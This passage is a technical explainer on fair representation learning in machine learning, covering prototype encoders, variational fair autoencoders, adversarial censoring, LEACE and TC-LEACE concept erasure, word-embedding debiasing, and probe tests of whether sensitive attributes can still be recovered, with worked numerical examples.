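Relabelling and reweighing use only the recorded outcomes, so they can't separate accurate records from false ones. The second bank described earlier had the same totals as the first, but only because its staff had entered 100 of group B's repayments as defaults. Relabelling would change 50 records in each group at both banks. At the second bank, all 50 changes in A would be wrong, since those people did repay. If the bank chose among B's 300 recorded defaulters at random, only about 17 of the 50 changes in B would correct a false entry. The remedy is to find out how staff recorded late payments, which requires information from outside the dataset.

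A recorded gap can also have an acceptable explanation. Kamiran and Calders give the example of a car insurer that might refuse more men than women because more of the men have had several accidents. Their methods would remove that difference along with any unfair one.

The opposite problem is an outcome that measures the wrong thing for everyone. Feldman and colleagues note that the firefighters' exam may not have measured who would do the job well. If every group had passed at the same rate, M would be zero and every weight would be 1, so neither method would change anything, but an employer could still promote the wrong people in every group. Quantile repair would not change the outcome either. In Obermeyer and colleagues' study of health care, the improvement came from replacing cost with a measure of illness, a change that balancing the existing records could not have produced.

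## Learning representations that hide group membership

Quantile repair changes one input at a time, so combinations of inputs can still reveal a person's group. A learned encoder transforms all the inputs together. A developer fits the encoder using data from past cases: the inputs X, the sensitive attribute S and usually the outcomes Y. An algorithm adjusts the encoder until its output, the representation Z, reveals little about S but still describes each person well enough to be useful.

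*Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) treats many of these methods as versions of one problem, that of keeping as much information about each person as possible while keeping unfairness below a set limit. The methods differ mainly in how they measure what Z reveals about S.

### Prototypes

The method that Zemel and colleagues published in 2013 describes each person by their similarity to K prototypes. A prototype, v_k, is an imaginary applicant with a value for every input. The encoder gives person n a probability of belonging to each one:

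M_nk = exp(−d(x_n, v_k)) / Σ_j exp(−d(x_n, v_j))

Here d is a squared distance in which each input has its own weight. The value of exp(−d) is larger for shorter distances, and dividing by the total makes the K probabilities add up to 1. Suppose income is the only input, measured in units of $10,000 and given a weight of 1, and there are prototypes at 3 and 5. An applicant who earns $45,000 is at squared distances of 2.25 and 0.25 from them, so the encoder assigns probabilities of 12% and 88%.

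The algorithm adjusts the prototypes, the input weights and a predicted chance of repayment for each prototype, w_k. It minimises a loss with three parts, whose importance the developer sets through A_z, A_x and A_y:

L = A_z L_z + A_x L_x + A_y L_y

The first part measures parity:

L_z = Σ_k |M̄_k(A) − M̄_k(B)|

M̄_k(A) is the average probability that a member of group A is assigned to prototype k. L_z is zero when the two groups have the same average for every prototype.

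The second part measures how much of the original description survives:

L_x = Σ_n (x_n − x̂_n)², where x̂_n = Σ_k M_nk v_k

The reconstruction, x̂_n, is a guess at the person's inputs based only on their probabilities. For the applicant above, it is an income of about $47,600. This part discourages the encoder from discarding everything that doesn't help to predict Y, which matters if other people want to use the representation for other purposes.

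The third part measures prediction error:

L_y = −Σ_n [y_n log ŷ_n + (1 − y_n) log(1 − ŷ_n)], where ŷ_n = Σ_k M_nk w_k

If the prototypes' chances of repayment are 30% and 70%, the applicant's predicted chance, ŷ_n, is 65%. This prediction adds 0.43 to the loss if the applicant repaid and 1.06 if they defaulted.

The output is an encoder that turns any person, including someone new, into K probabilities. If the parity loss is zero, the average prediction is the same in both groups. To prove this, write out the average for group A, which has n_A members, and change the order of the sums:

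(1/n_A) Σ_(n in A) ŷ_n = (1/n_A) Σ_(n in A) Σ_k M_nk w_k = Σ_k w_k M̄_k(A)

The same steps for group B give Σ_k w_k M̄_k(B). If M̄_k(A) = M̄_k(B) for every k, the two averages are equal.

The proof also bounds the gap between the two groups' average predictions when parity is imperfect. The differences M̄_k(A) − M̄_k(B) add up to zero, so the positive ones add up to half of L_z. Since each w_k lies between 0 and 1, the gap is at most L_z / 2.

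Equal average predictions don't guarantee equal approval rates. If everyone in group A has a predicted chance of 50%, while half of group B has 30% and the other half has 70%, the averages match. But a bank that requires at least 60% would approve half of group B and nobody in group A.

Zemel and colleagues tested the method on three datasets that later papers reused.

| Dataset | People | Outcome | Sensitive attribute |
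|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | Good or bad credit | Age |
| Adult (American census) | 45,222 | Income above $50,000 | Sex |
| Heritage Health | 147,473 | Any days in hospital during the year | Age |

"Learning Fair Representations" compares its prototype method with ordinary logistic regression, logistic regression with a fairness penalty, and a version of Kamiran and Calders' relabelling. The prototype method had very small gaps between groups on all three datasets and remained fairly accurate. Relabelling did well on Adult but much worse on the larger health dataset. The prototype method also gave the most consistent predictions to people with similar inputs, which is a rough test of individual fairness.

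On Adult, the average probability of belonging to a given prototype differed between men and women by at most 0.27 percentage points. Zemel and colleagues concluded that the representation had "essentially forgotten" the sensitive attribute. That is reasonable if a user receives only one randomly drawn prototype per person. With ten prototypes, no rule based on that draw could produce a gap above 1.35 points. But the small difference in averages is weak evidence about what a user could infer from all the probabilities, as the earlier example with two prototypes showed. A linear probe predicted S much less accurately from the probabilities than from the raw inputs, although a linear probe can miss more complicated patterns.

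In one version, the distance uses different input weights for each group, so the same trait can count differently in each. On the Adult dataset, the weight for never having married differed most between men and women. Because the weights depend on group, the encoder needs each new applicant's group as an input.

### Variational autoencoders

The whole distribution of Z, including its spread, must match between groups to hide S from a user who receives the full representation. *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, 2015) added a penalty for differences between the groups' distributions.

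An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. An encoder compresses each person's inputs into Z, and a decoder reconstructs the inputs from Z. In the variational type, the encoder outputs a bell curve for each person and draws Z from it. The fair version also gives S to the decoder. In its simplest form, training maximises the average of

log p(x | z, s) − KL(q(z | x, s) ‖ p(z))

The first term is larger when the decoder reconstructs the inputs accurately. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the person's bell curve, q, is from a standard bell curve, p, that is the same for everyone. It therefore acts as a penalty on storing information in Z. Storing S in Z would increase this penalty without improving the reconstruction, since the decoder already receives S.

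This form does not use Y, so if Y and S are correlated, the encoder may remove information needed to predict Y. Louizos and colleagues therefore also train the representation to predict Y, but this can bring back information about S. In the lending example, if the representation revealed exactly who repaid, a probe could predict group A for repayers and group B for defaulters and be right 60% of the time.

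Their extra penalty, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), limits this leakage. It compares pairs of people using a similarity k, which is 1 for identical representations and approaches 0 as they move apart:

k(z, z′) = exp(−γ‖z − z′‖²)

MMD = average k within A + average k within B − 2 × average k between A and B

The number γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If Z has the same distribution in both groups, pairs from different groups are as similar on average as pairs from the same group, and the MMD is zero. With unlimited data, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

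In the example with two prototypes, everyone in A has a 50% probability of belonging to the first, while half of B has a 100% probability and the other half 0%. Both groups average 50%, so the parity loss is zero. If z is the probability of belonging to the first prototype and γ is 1, the average similarity is 1 within A, 0.684 within B and 0.779 between the two groups. The MMD is 0.126, so training would penalise the difference.

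Comparing every pair is slow, so Louizos and colleagues use an approximation based on 500 random features. The penalty is only one part of a weighted objective, so training can leave some of the difference in place. They reported in 2015 that their method removed unwanted information better than earlier ones. They used the same three datasets as Zemel and colleagues, but they list sex as the sensitive attribute for German credit and age for Adult, while Zemel and colleagues list the reverse. It is therefore unclear how directly the results compare.

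### Adversarial training

The MMD applies the same similarity formula throughout training. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) replaced the formula with an adversary, a neural network that learns to predict S from Z while the encoder is still training. When the adversary succeeds, training adjusts the encoder to remove the information that made the prediction possible.

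Their system has four networks. The encoder produces Z, and the other three use Z to reconstruct X, predict Y and predict S. The combined loss is

L = α × reconstruction error + β × D + γ × prediction error

where α, β and γ are weights that the developer chooses, and D measures how well the adversary predicts S:

D = average of [s log a(z) + (1 − s) log(1 − a(z))]

Here s is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, and a(z) is the adversary's estimate of the chance that s is 1. D is zero for an adversary that is always right and certain. For two groups of equal size, it is −0.69 for an adversary that always answers 50%. Training alternates between the two sides:

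1. Take a random batch of records and calculate Z with the current encoder.
2. Adjust the adversary to increase D, leaving the other networks unchanged.
3. On the next batch, adjust the other three networks to reduce L, leaving the adversary unchanged.
4. Repeat, then keep the encoder and discard the adversary.

Without the reconstruction and prediction errors, the encoder could succeed by giving everyone the same representation.

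Alternating training between the encoder and the adversary is difficult. If the adversary is too good, its feedback to the encoder becomes weak, and if it is too poor, the feedback is uninformative. Edwards and Storkey tried pausing the adversary when its accuracy exceeded 90% and pausing the encoder when the adversary's accuracy was below 60%. This sometimes helped, but training is still not guaranteed to reach a good solution.

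They compared their adversarial encoder with the prototype method on Adult and on about 100,000 American hospital records, where the task was to predict readmission and S recorded whether the patient was white. They tried 100 settings of each method on five random divisions of the data. To compare the methods under different priorities, they scored models by accuracy minus t times the gap between groups, with t ranging from 0 to 3. The adversarial encoder scored higher at every value of t on both datasets, and most of the differences were statistically significant. However, the prototype method often got stuck in training, which may explain part of its disadvantage.

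An adversarial encoder can also produce more varied representations than a prototype encoder. Edwards and Storkey used an adversarial encoder to remove text from photographs of faces. A prototype encoder would have had to rebuild each face as a blend of template faces.

Madras and colleagues showed in 2018 that the adversary's score determines which definition of fairness the encoder aims for. Edwards and Storkey's score counts every person equally, so a small group has little influence. Madras and colleagues instead calculate the adversary's average error in each group and then add the two:

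score for demographic parity = 1 − (error in A + error in B)

For the best possible adversary, the score equals the earlier limit on the gap in approval rates, 1 − 2 × BER, so reducing the score lowers that limit.

The difference matters when groups are unequal in size. Suppose there are 950 people in A and 50 in B, and that 38 members of A and 30 of B share one value of Z. An adversary that maximises overall accuracy will guess "A" for everyone, which is wrong 50 times. Guessing "B" only for people with that value would be wrong 58 times, so Z appears to reveal nothing about group membership. But the second rule is wrong for only 4% of A and 40% of B, which gives a score of 0.56. A bank that refused everyone with that value would create a gap of 56 percentage points between the groups' refusal rates.

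To aim for equalized odds, Madras and colleagues also give the adversary Y and calculate its error separately for each combination of group and outcome:

score for equalized odds = 2 − (error for A, repaid + error for A, defaulted + error for B, repaid + error for B, defaulted)

The score compares repayers with repayers and defaulters with defaulters, so a difference in base rates no longer helps the adversary. The encoder can therefore keep information about repayment even when repayment is more common in one group. Using the errors for only one outcome gives a score for equal opportunity.

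Madras and colleagues tested the encoders on Adult by freezing each one and training an ordinary classifier, with no fairness term, on its output. Each score tended to give the best balance of accuracy and fairness for the definition it targeted, but less consistently at larger gaps, which they attributed to unstable training. Their score for demographic parity also did better than Edwards and Storkey's.

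### Linear concept erasure

Many developers start with a representation from a large pretrained model and don't want to retrain it. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, gives a formula that turns each person's existing representation, x, into an edited version, z. Fitting the formula requires data on group membership, S, but no gradual training or adversary.

Its aim is linear guardedness, which means that, for any convex loss, no linear predictor of S has a lower average loss than the best constant guess. A linear predictor multiplies each number in z by a weight, adds the results and adds a constant. Convex losses include squared error and the log loss used above.

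A representation is linearly guarded exactly when the groups have the same mean:

E[z | S = A] = E[z | S = B]

If both groups have the same mean, no linear predictor of group membership can beat the best constant guess under a convex loss. Because the loss is convex, replacing each person's prediction with their group's average prediction can't increase the average loss. Because the predictor is linear, a group's average prediction equals the prediction at the group's mean. Equal means therefore give both groups the same prediction, and this constant does at least as well as the original predictor.

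Any linear score therefore has the same average in both groups. But as with prototypes, approval rates can still differ once a bank applies a cutoff.

Many edits would equalise the means. LEACE selects the one with the smallest average squared change to the representation, among edits that multiply x by a matrix and add a constant:

z = x − W⁻¹ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the overall mean. W rescales the data so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two directions are correlated. P keeps only the part that lies along the difference between the groups, and W⁻¹ reverses the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes that part from x. For two groups, the formula simplifies to

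z = x − δ × [δᵀ V⁻¹ (x − μ)] / [δᵀ V⁻¹ δ]

where δ is the difference between the group means and V is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together.

Suppose a representation contains an income score and a savings score for each of four applicants. The table compares LEACE with setting every income score to the average, which is zero.

| Applicant | Original (income, savings) | Income set to zero | LEACE |
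|---|---|---|---|
| First in A | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Second in A | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| First in B | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Second in B | (−2, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |

The original means are (1, 0) for A and (−1, 0) for B, so δ is (2, 0). The variances are 2 for income and 1 for savings, and their covariance is 1. With these values the formula reduces to z = (savings, savings), so LEACE replaces each income score with its best linear estimate from savings. Both edits give each group a mean of (0, 0), but the average squared change is 1 for LEACE and 2 for setting income to zero.

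The smaller change mainly helps models already trained on the original numbers. Both edits in the table leave the savings score as the only source of information, so a linear model retrained from scratch could make the same predictions from either.

*LEACE* tests the method on short biographies labelled with gender and profession, using representations from the language model BERT. After the edit, linear probes could no longer predict gender better than chance. The method was also about 100 times faster than an earlier method based on adversarial training. The table shows the effect on predicting professions. The gap combines the differences between men's and women's true positive rates across all professions.

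| | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Original representation | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, with the classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Refitting the classifier reversed about two thirds of the improvement. This seriously limits a representation that other people will use, because they will normally train their own classifiers on it. The result doesn't contradict the proof, which is about average scores across whole groups and doesn't guarantee equal true positive rates.

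He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, changed the target of LEACE to address a related problem. When S and Y are associated, equalising the groups' overall means can create differences between people with the same outcome. Suppose a credit score averages 0.7 among repayers and 0.3 among defaulters, in both groups. In the lending example, 60% of group A and 40% of group B repaid, so the average score is 0.54 in A and 0.46 in B. In general, if the averages for each outcome are the same in both groups, then

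average score in A − average score in B = (gap in base rates) × (repayers' average − defaulters' average)

Here 0.08 = 0.20 × 0.40. LEACE forces the left side to be zero. Since the base rates differ, a linear score must either give repayers and defaulters the same average score or give the groups different average scores among people with the same outcome.

TC-LEACE, the version by He and colleagues, removes the difference between the group means separately among repayers and among defaulters. It leaves any overall difference that comes from the base rates. The choice resembles the one between Madras and colleagues' two adversary scores, since TC-LEACE aims for a linear form of equalized odds. The developer needs S and Y to fit the edit but needs neither to apply it to new people.

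The researchers tested TC-LEACE on 19,237 chest X-rays in a privacy study. They wanted to let users detect pneumothorax without revealing whether the patient had a chest tube, a sign of past treatment. Pneumothorax appeared in about 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. TC-LEACE recovered most of the accuracy that linear models lost under LEACE. Among patients with the same diagnosis, it left the tube about as detectable as LEACE did, within a margin set in advance. In tests on 85 pairs of traits in celebrity photographs, it helped mainly when the traits were strongly associated.

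### Adding noise to a separate branch

Another recent approach puts information about S in its own part of the representation and adds noise to that part. *FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) attaches two small sets of trainable weights to a frozen image model. One produces a task branch for predicting Y, and the other produces a sensitive branch for predicting S. The method limits the length of the sensitive branch, adds random noise to it and joins it to the task branch. Training also penalises overlap between the branches and any gap in positive predictions between groups.

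When the task was to predict whether a celebrity was smiling, accuracy rose from 89.6% to 93.1%, and the gap in positive predictions between men and women fell from 16.4 percentage points to 9.1. But a version with only the task branch and the penalty on predictions reduced the gap to 11.1 points, so most of the reduction didn't require the noisy branch.

The evidence that the representation hides gender is also weaker than it first appears. A probe identified gender with 68.3% accuracy from the task branch alone but only 52.1% from the combined representation. Since the combined representation contains the whole task branch, a better probe should reach at least 68.3% on it. The noise offers little protection if a user can obtain many noisy copies of the same person's representation. When Tang and colleagues averaged 50 copies of the sensitive branch, the probe's accuracy rose to 92.5%.

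### A pretrained model for tables

All the methods above fit an encoder or an edit to a particular dataset. A tabular foundation model is a pretrained network that can make predictions from a new table without further training. For example, a bank gives it the records of past applicants, with their outcomes, and the inputs of new applicants. The network processes all of this together and predicts the new applicants' outcomes. Since the bank doesn't train the network, the bank can't add a fairness penalty during training.

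Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, built the correction into the pretraining. Their model, FairTFM, hides whichever column the bank marks as sensitive. Each round of pretraining works as follows:

1. Generate an artificial table with inputs and an outcome.
2. Remove one input at random and treat it as S, dividing its values into groups if necessary.
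3. Split the rows into examples, which include Y and S, and test rows, which include only the other inputs.
4. Calculate a representation of each test row and use it to predict both Y and S.
5. Adjust the predictors to be more accurate, and adjust the encoder to make Y easier to predict and S harder.

The model performs the last step with a gradient reversal layer. This layer passes the representation to the predictor of S unchanged, but reverses the sign of the correction that returns to the encoder. In effect, the encoder minimises

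error in predicting Y − λ × error in predicting S

A larger λ puts more weight on hiding S. The method is still adversarial training, but a single predictor of S works for every table, so developers don't have to train a new adversary each time the sensitive column changes. The bank must know the sensitive attribute of the past applicants in its examples, but doesn't need to know it for new applicants.

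Kenfack and colleagues measured leakage by training probes on Alabama data from an income-prediction task. The table shows the results averaged over sex, race and age.

| What the probe received | AUC for predicting S |
|---|---|
| Raw inputs | 0.783 |
| Representation from a similar network without fairness training | 0.746 |
| FairTFM representation, λ = 25 | 0.542 |

The ordinary network hid little of S, although it never received S for the people whose group the probe predicted. FairTFM removed most of the information about S that the probe could find. With a much weaker setting, λ = 0.7, a probe for income reached an AUC of 0.805, compared with 0.823 for the ordinary network. The encoder therefore kept most of the useful information at that setting, but it may have kept less at λ = 25, where it hid S best. The paper describes the probes as linear in one place and as XGBoost, a more flexible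 method based on decision trees, in another. A low score from a linear probe would be weaker evidence that S was hidden.

Kenfack and colleagues then tested FairTFM on 120 prediction tasks from American census surveys, covering five outcomes, three sensitive attributes and eight states. Compared with the strongest ordinary tabular foundation model, FairTFM reduced unfairness by 32% to 75%, depending on λ and the fairness measure, and lost 2% to 11% of accuracy. Some of the lost accuracy may come from its deliberately small network. They also compared it with an ordinary model that had the same basic design and was trained for the same amount on the same artificial data. FairTFM was fairer from early in training onwards, which is good evidence that the fairness training caused the improvement. Results on 12 tasks from other sources were similar.

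The paper defines a fair representation as one that reveals nothing about S among people with the same outcome, which corresponds to equalized odds. But the network predicts S without being given the test row's outcome. By Madras and colleagues' reasoning, this training objective corresponds to demographic parity instead, though FairTFM improved both measures in the tests.

Kenfack and colleagues used the representations to train separate classifiers on the Alabama data. With sex as the sensitive attribute, FairTFM balanced accuracy and fairness better than Zemel and colleagues' prototypes. But with age as the sensitive attribute, conventional models designed for a single task and trained with a fairness constraint balanced accuracy and equalized odds better than FairTFM.

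## Whether group membership can still be recovered

After fitting an encoder, a developer needs to check how much information about the sensitive attribute, S, remains in the representation, Z. The usual check uses a probe:

1. Freeze the encoder and calculate Z for people whose group is known.
2. Train the probe on some of these people to predict S from Z.
3. Test it on the others, and compare its score with the score of a guess made without Z.

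Whether a probe appears to recover group membership depends on how its performance is measured. If 90% of people belong to group A, a probe that always answers "A" is 90% accurate but has learned nothing from the representation. Its AUC is 0.5 and its balanced error rate is 50%, the same as random guessing, so these measures make leakage easier to recognise.

A successful probe proves that Z contains information about S, but a failed one doesn't rule it out, because a different type of probe or more training data might still reveal some. Chouldechova and Roth warn that users may recover S if their models are more powerful than those the producer used to hide it, which makes it hard for a regulator to certify that a representation is safe.

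The choice of probe can change the result completely. In a study by He and colleagues, four pretrained models each turned photographs of celebrities into embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the images. The researchers then used LEACE to hide one attribute at a time, for 85 pairs of a task and a sensitive attribute. LEACE equalises group averages, so it protects only against linear probes, and only on the data used to fit it.

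| Probe for S after LEACE | AUC, averaged over the 85 pairs |
|---|---|
| Linear, tested on the data used to fit LEACE | 0.5 |
| Linear, tested on new people | 0.538 to 0.554 |
| Small neural network, tested on new people | 0.863 to 0.903 |

The mathematics of LEACE guarantees the score of 0.5, however much other information remains. A developer who ran only that test would wrongly conclude that group membership could no longer be recovered from the embeddings.

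### Word embeddings

The best-known dispute about leakage concerns word embeddings, which give each word a list of numbers, or vector, based on the words that tend to appear near it. Words with similar meanings have similar vectors. Differences between vectors also carry meaning, so subtracting "woman" from "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king". Developers have used these vectors in programs that rank web pages and read CVs.

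In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) examined an embedding that was trained on Google News and represents each word as 300 numbers. The same arithmetic that links "king" to "queen" linked "computer programmer" to "homemaker". They described how a search engine that used the embedding might rank the page of a computer science student named Mary below that of one named John, even if the pages were otherwise identical.

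Their main correction has four steps:

1. Take ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and subtract one vector from the other in each pair.
2. Find the single direction that best accounts for the ten differences. This is the gender direction, g, a vector of length 1.
3. Remove that direction from every word that isn't gendered by definition, and rescale the result to length 1.
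4. Adjust pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that both are equally close to every neutral word, such as "babysit".

For a word with vector w, the third step is

w′ = (w − (w·g) g) / ‖w − (w·g) g‖

where w·g measures how far the word lies along the gender direction. To decide which words to leave alone, the researchers listed 218 gendered words using dictionary definitions, then trained a classifier that extended the list to 6,449 of the embedding's 3 million words and phrases.

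"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" tested its correction by generating 150 analogies for "she" and "he" and asking ten people to rate each one. The share of analogies that most raters considered stereotypical fell from 19% to 6%. "He is to doctor as she is to" now produced "physician" instead of "nurse". Scores on three standard tests of embedding quality changed by at most 0.4 points.

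Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that gender could also affect the distances between neutral words. In the original embedding, "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of its similarity with "softball" to gender. After the correction, "receptionist" was no longer among the occupations closest to "softball". But they had no reliable measure of how much such indirect bias there should be, so they judged the improvement by examples.

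In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) labelled each neutral word as male or female by its position between "he" and "she" in the original embedding, then tried to recover those labels from the corrected vectors. They also tested GN-GloVe, an embedding whose training concentrates gender information in one number that users can drop.

| | Google News, original | Google News, corrected | GloVe, ordinary | GN-GloVe |
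|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match the labels | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Words classified correctly | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation between a word's original bias and its neighbours' | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |

In the clustering test, an algorithm divided the 500 most male-associated words and the 500 most female-associated words into two clusters by similarity, without seeing any labels. In the classification test, a probe that could learn curved boundaries trained on 1,000 words and then predicted the labels of 4,000 others. The correlation test compared each word's original bias with the share of male-associated words among its nearest neighbours.

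A made-up example shows why so much gender information survived debiasing. Each word has three numbers, the first of which is gender. "Nurse" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), "receptionist" is (0.6, 0.768, 0.224) and "captain" is (−0.6, 0, 0.8). To find the similarity of two words, we multiply their matching numbers and add the products.

| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| "Nurse" and "receptionist" | 0.97 | 0.96 |
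| "Nurse" and "captain" | −0.36 | 0 |
| "Receptionist" and "captain" | −0.18 | 0.28 |

The correction sets the first number to zero for all three words. "Nurse" is still much closer to "receptionist" than to "captain", because the other numbers also reflect which words each one tends to appear near. Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the direction they found from ten pairs of gendered words, but the stereotyped words also differed in other directions.

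Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the methods mostly hide the bias instead of removing it. They tested the words with the strongest original associations, so their scores would probably be lower for typical words. Some of the surviving similarity is legitimate. As Bolukbasi and colleagues point out, "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male, but they are similar for reasons unrelated to gender.

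A CV classifier trained on biased hiring decisions could learn to favour some male-associated words and then extend that preference to others. Gonen and Goldberg show that word embeddings still contain the information needed for this after debiasing, but they didn't train such a classifier.

### Why some networks can't remove information

Debiasing removed only one direction from the word embeddings. Neural encoders can transform their inputs far more thoroughly, but Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, prove that one common type of encoder removes no information.

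The theorem applies to deterministic networks, which always give the same output for the same input. The networks' activations must also be one-to-one. An activation is the function a layer applies to each weighted sum of its inputs, and it is one-to-one if different inputs always produce different outputs. Sigmoid and tanh, two standard activations, are one-to-one.

The proof uses entropy, H, which measures uncertainty. The mutual information between X and S is

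I(X; S) = H(X) + H(S) − H(X, S)

If every layer is one-to-one, each application has its own representation. Knowing Z is then equivalent to knowing X, so H(Z) = H(X) and H(Z, S) = H(X, S). Substituting these into the formula gives

I(Z; S) = I(X; S)

The encoder has relabelled the applications without hiding anything from a user who can learn the new labels.

Suppose a lender's encoder takes two inputs, income (1 if high, 0 if not) and north (1 if the applicant lives in the north, 0 if not). Training has reduced the weight on north almost to zero, so the encoder outputs tanh(income + 0.001 × north).

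| High income | Lives in the north | Exact output | Rounded output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.0000 | 0.0 |
| No | Yes | 0.0010 | 0.0 |
| Yes | No | 0.7616 | 0.8 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.7620 | 0.8 |

Postcode barely affects the exact output, but the four values are all different, so a user can still tell from them where each person lives. Rounding the output to one decimal place removes that information and keeps the information about income.

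Coarse rounding is therefore one exception to the theorem. Randomness is another, since adding enough noise to the output would also make the two postcodes hard to distinguish. The theorem also doesn't cover ReLU, a popular activation that replaces every negative number with zero and so can merge different inputs. But with ReLU, when the inputs take only certain values, the amount of information about S changes in jumps, so training by small adjustments works poorly.

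The theorem's proof needs each whole layer to be one-to-one, which a one-to-one activation doesn't ensure. If the weight on postcode were exactly zero, the example's encoder would lose the postcode despite using tanh. The theorem also covers only what a user could recover in principle. Cerrato and colleagues acknowledge that an encoder can push the groups so close together that they are hard for a real probe to separate.

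They therefore tested eight methods on six datasets, which covered criminal records, bank marketing, German credit, the Adult census data, and more recent census data from Alaska and Hawaii. For each combination, they divided the data at random 15 times and trained the method at 11 strengths of fairness penalty, from none to the maximum. They then looked for a good probe for each representation using automated machine learning, software that tries many types of model and settings. The study took about 225,000 model fits and 110,000 automated probe fits.

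| Method | How it hides S | Random or rounded output | Could probes still find S? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BinaryMI | Penalises mutual information | Both | Not at strong settings |
| DetBinaryMI | Penalises mutual information | Rounded | Not at strong settings |
| Variational fair autoencoder | MMD penalty and a decoder that receives S | Random | Not at strong settings |
| ICVAE | Variational autoencoder with an information penalty | Random | Not at strong settings |
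| DebiasClassifier | Adversary | Neither | Yes |
| Deep Domain Confusion | MMD penalty | Neither | Yes |
| NVP | Collects information about S in one number and sets it to zero | Neither | Yes |
| Prototypes | Equalises average probabilities | Neither, in the version tested | Yes |

With the four leaky methods, group membership S could still be predicted well above chance at many or all strengths of the penalty. The variational fair autoencoder and Deep Domain Confusion both penalise the same statistical difference between groups, but only the variational fair autoencoder, whose output is random, hid S. The two methods differ in other ways too, so the comparison supports the theorem but doesn't show that randomness made the difference. DetBinaryMI is more informative because it is BinaryMI without the randomness, and rounding alone was enough to hide S.

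Whether group membership can be recovered from prototypes depends on what users receive. Zemel and colleagues' guarantee is safest when each person gets one prototype drawn at random, but the software that Cerrato and colleagues used returned continuous numbers with no randomness. A version of DebiasClassifier with ReLU also did not consistently remove S, so a model can fail to remove it even when the theorem doesn't apply.

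All eight methods had roughly similar trade-offs between accuracy and fairness in their decisions. DebiasClassifier, which leaks group membership, did best on the criminal records. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that some methods look fair because their final classifier is weak. If S and Y are associated, a classifier that predicts Y poorly also tends to treat the groups alike. Someone else could train a stronger classifier on Z, so fair decisions by the producer's model are poor evidence that Z is safe to share.

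### Leakage among people with the same outcome

Most probes predict S across the whole population. They can miss information about S that becomes readable once someone also knows the outcome, Y. He and colleagues call this conditional leakage and define it as any dependence between Z and S among people with the same Y.

Recovering group membership from the representation Z is different from guessing it from the outcome Y alone, which is called imputation here. In the lending example, knowing whether someone repaid is enough to guess their group correctly 60% of the time, and editing Z can't prevent that.

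But editing Z can create conditional leakage. In the earlier LEACE example, the average credit score is higher in group A only because more of A repaid. Lowering every score in A by 0.04 and raising every score in B by 0.04 would equalise the averages without making the score less useful.

| Average score | Repayers | Defaulters | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, before | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
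| Group B, before | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Group A, after | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Group B, after | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

The edit removed the overall difference between the groups, but repayers in B now score 0.08 higher on average than repayers in A. Before the edit, repayers had the same average score in both groups, so that average could not be used to tell the groups apart.

A stronger method of erasure wouldn't solve this. He and colleagues prove that if base rates differ and Z is independent of S, then Z must either reveal nothing about Y or reveal information about S among people with the same Y. The second problem can occur even when base rates are equal. Suppose half of each group repaid, and Z is "yes" for repayers in A and defaulters in B, and "no" for everyone else. Half of each group has each answer, so Z alone reveals nothing about group membership, but anyone who also knows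 who repaid can identify everyone's group.

#### The chest X-ray study

He and colleagues are concerned with privacy rather than unequal decisions. In their chest X-ray study, a hospital wants to share embeddings for detecting pneumothorax (Y) without revealing which patients had a chest tube (S).

The two are strongly associated, so the diagnosis alone predicts the tube well. Its AUC is

½ + ½ × |P(Y = 1 | S = 1) − P(Y = 1 | S = 0)|

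which comes to 0.886 for these patients. A developer might use this figure as a limit, reasoning that a probe that scores below it has learned nothing beyond the diagnosis. After LEACE, a probe that saw only the embeddings reached 0.804 and would pass. But when the researchers compared patients with the same diagnosis, and also gave the probe that diagnosis, its AUC was 0.771, far above chance.

| Embeddings | AUC for the tube, all patients | AUC for the tube, same diagnosis | AUC for pneumothorax, linear model |
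|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.934 | 0.870 | 0.907 |
| After LEACE | 0.804 | 0.771 | 0.731 |
| After TC-LEACE | 0.857 | 0.767 | 0.865 |

TC-LEACE equalises averages separately for each diagnosis. The usual test on all patients would rank it as leaking more about group membership than LEACE, even though the two leaked almost equally among patients with the same diagnosis.

Neither edit protected the patients well, because neither was designed to stop non-linear probes. To isolate the effect of the target, the researchers also fitted each edit to the embeddings the hospital would release. Linear probes then scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. The difference between the two edits is real but small compared with what a neural network could still recover.

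A third method made it easier to tell which patients had tubes. It subtracts the average difference between patients with and without tubes, including the part that comes from their diagnoses. This separates patients who have the same diagnosis but differ in whether they had a tube. In tests on three image models, it raised a small neural network's AUC for detecting tubes among patients with the same diagnosis by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with the original embeddings.

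These figures come from one pair of traits at one hospital. Only 170 of the 19,237 images showed a tube without pneumothorax, so the estimates for patients without the diagnosis are rough.

#### The 85 pairs of attributes

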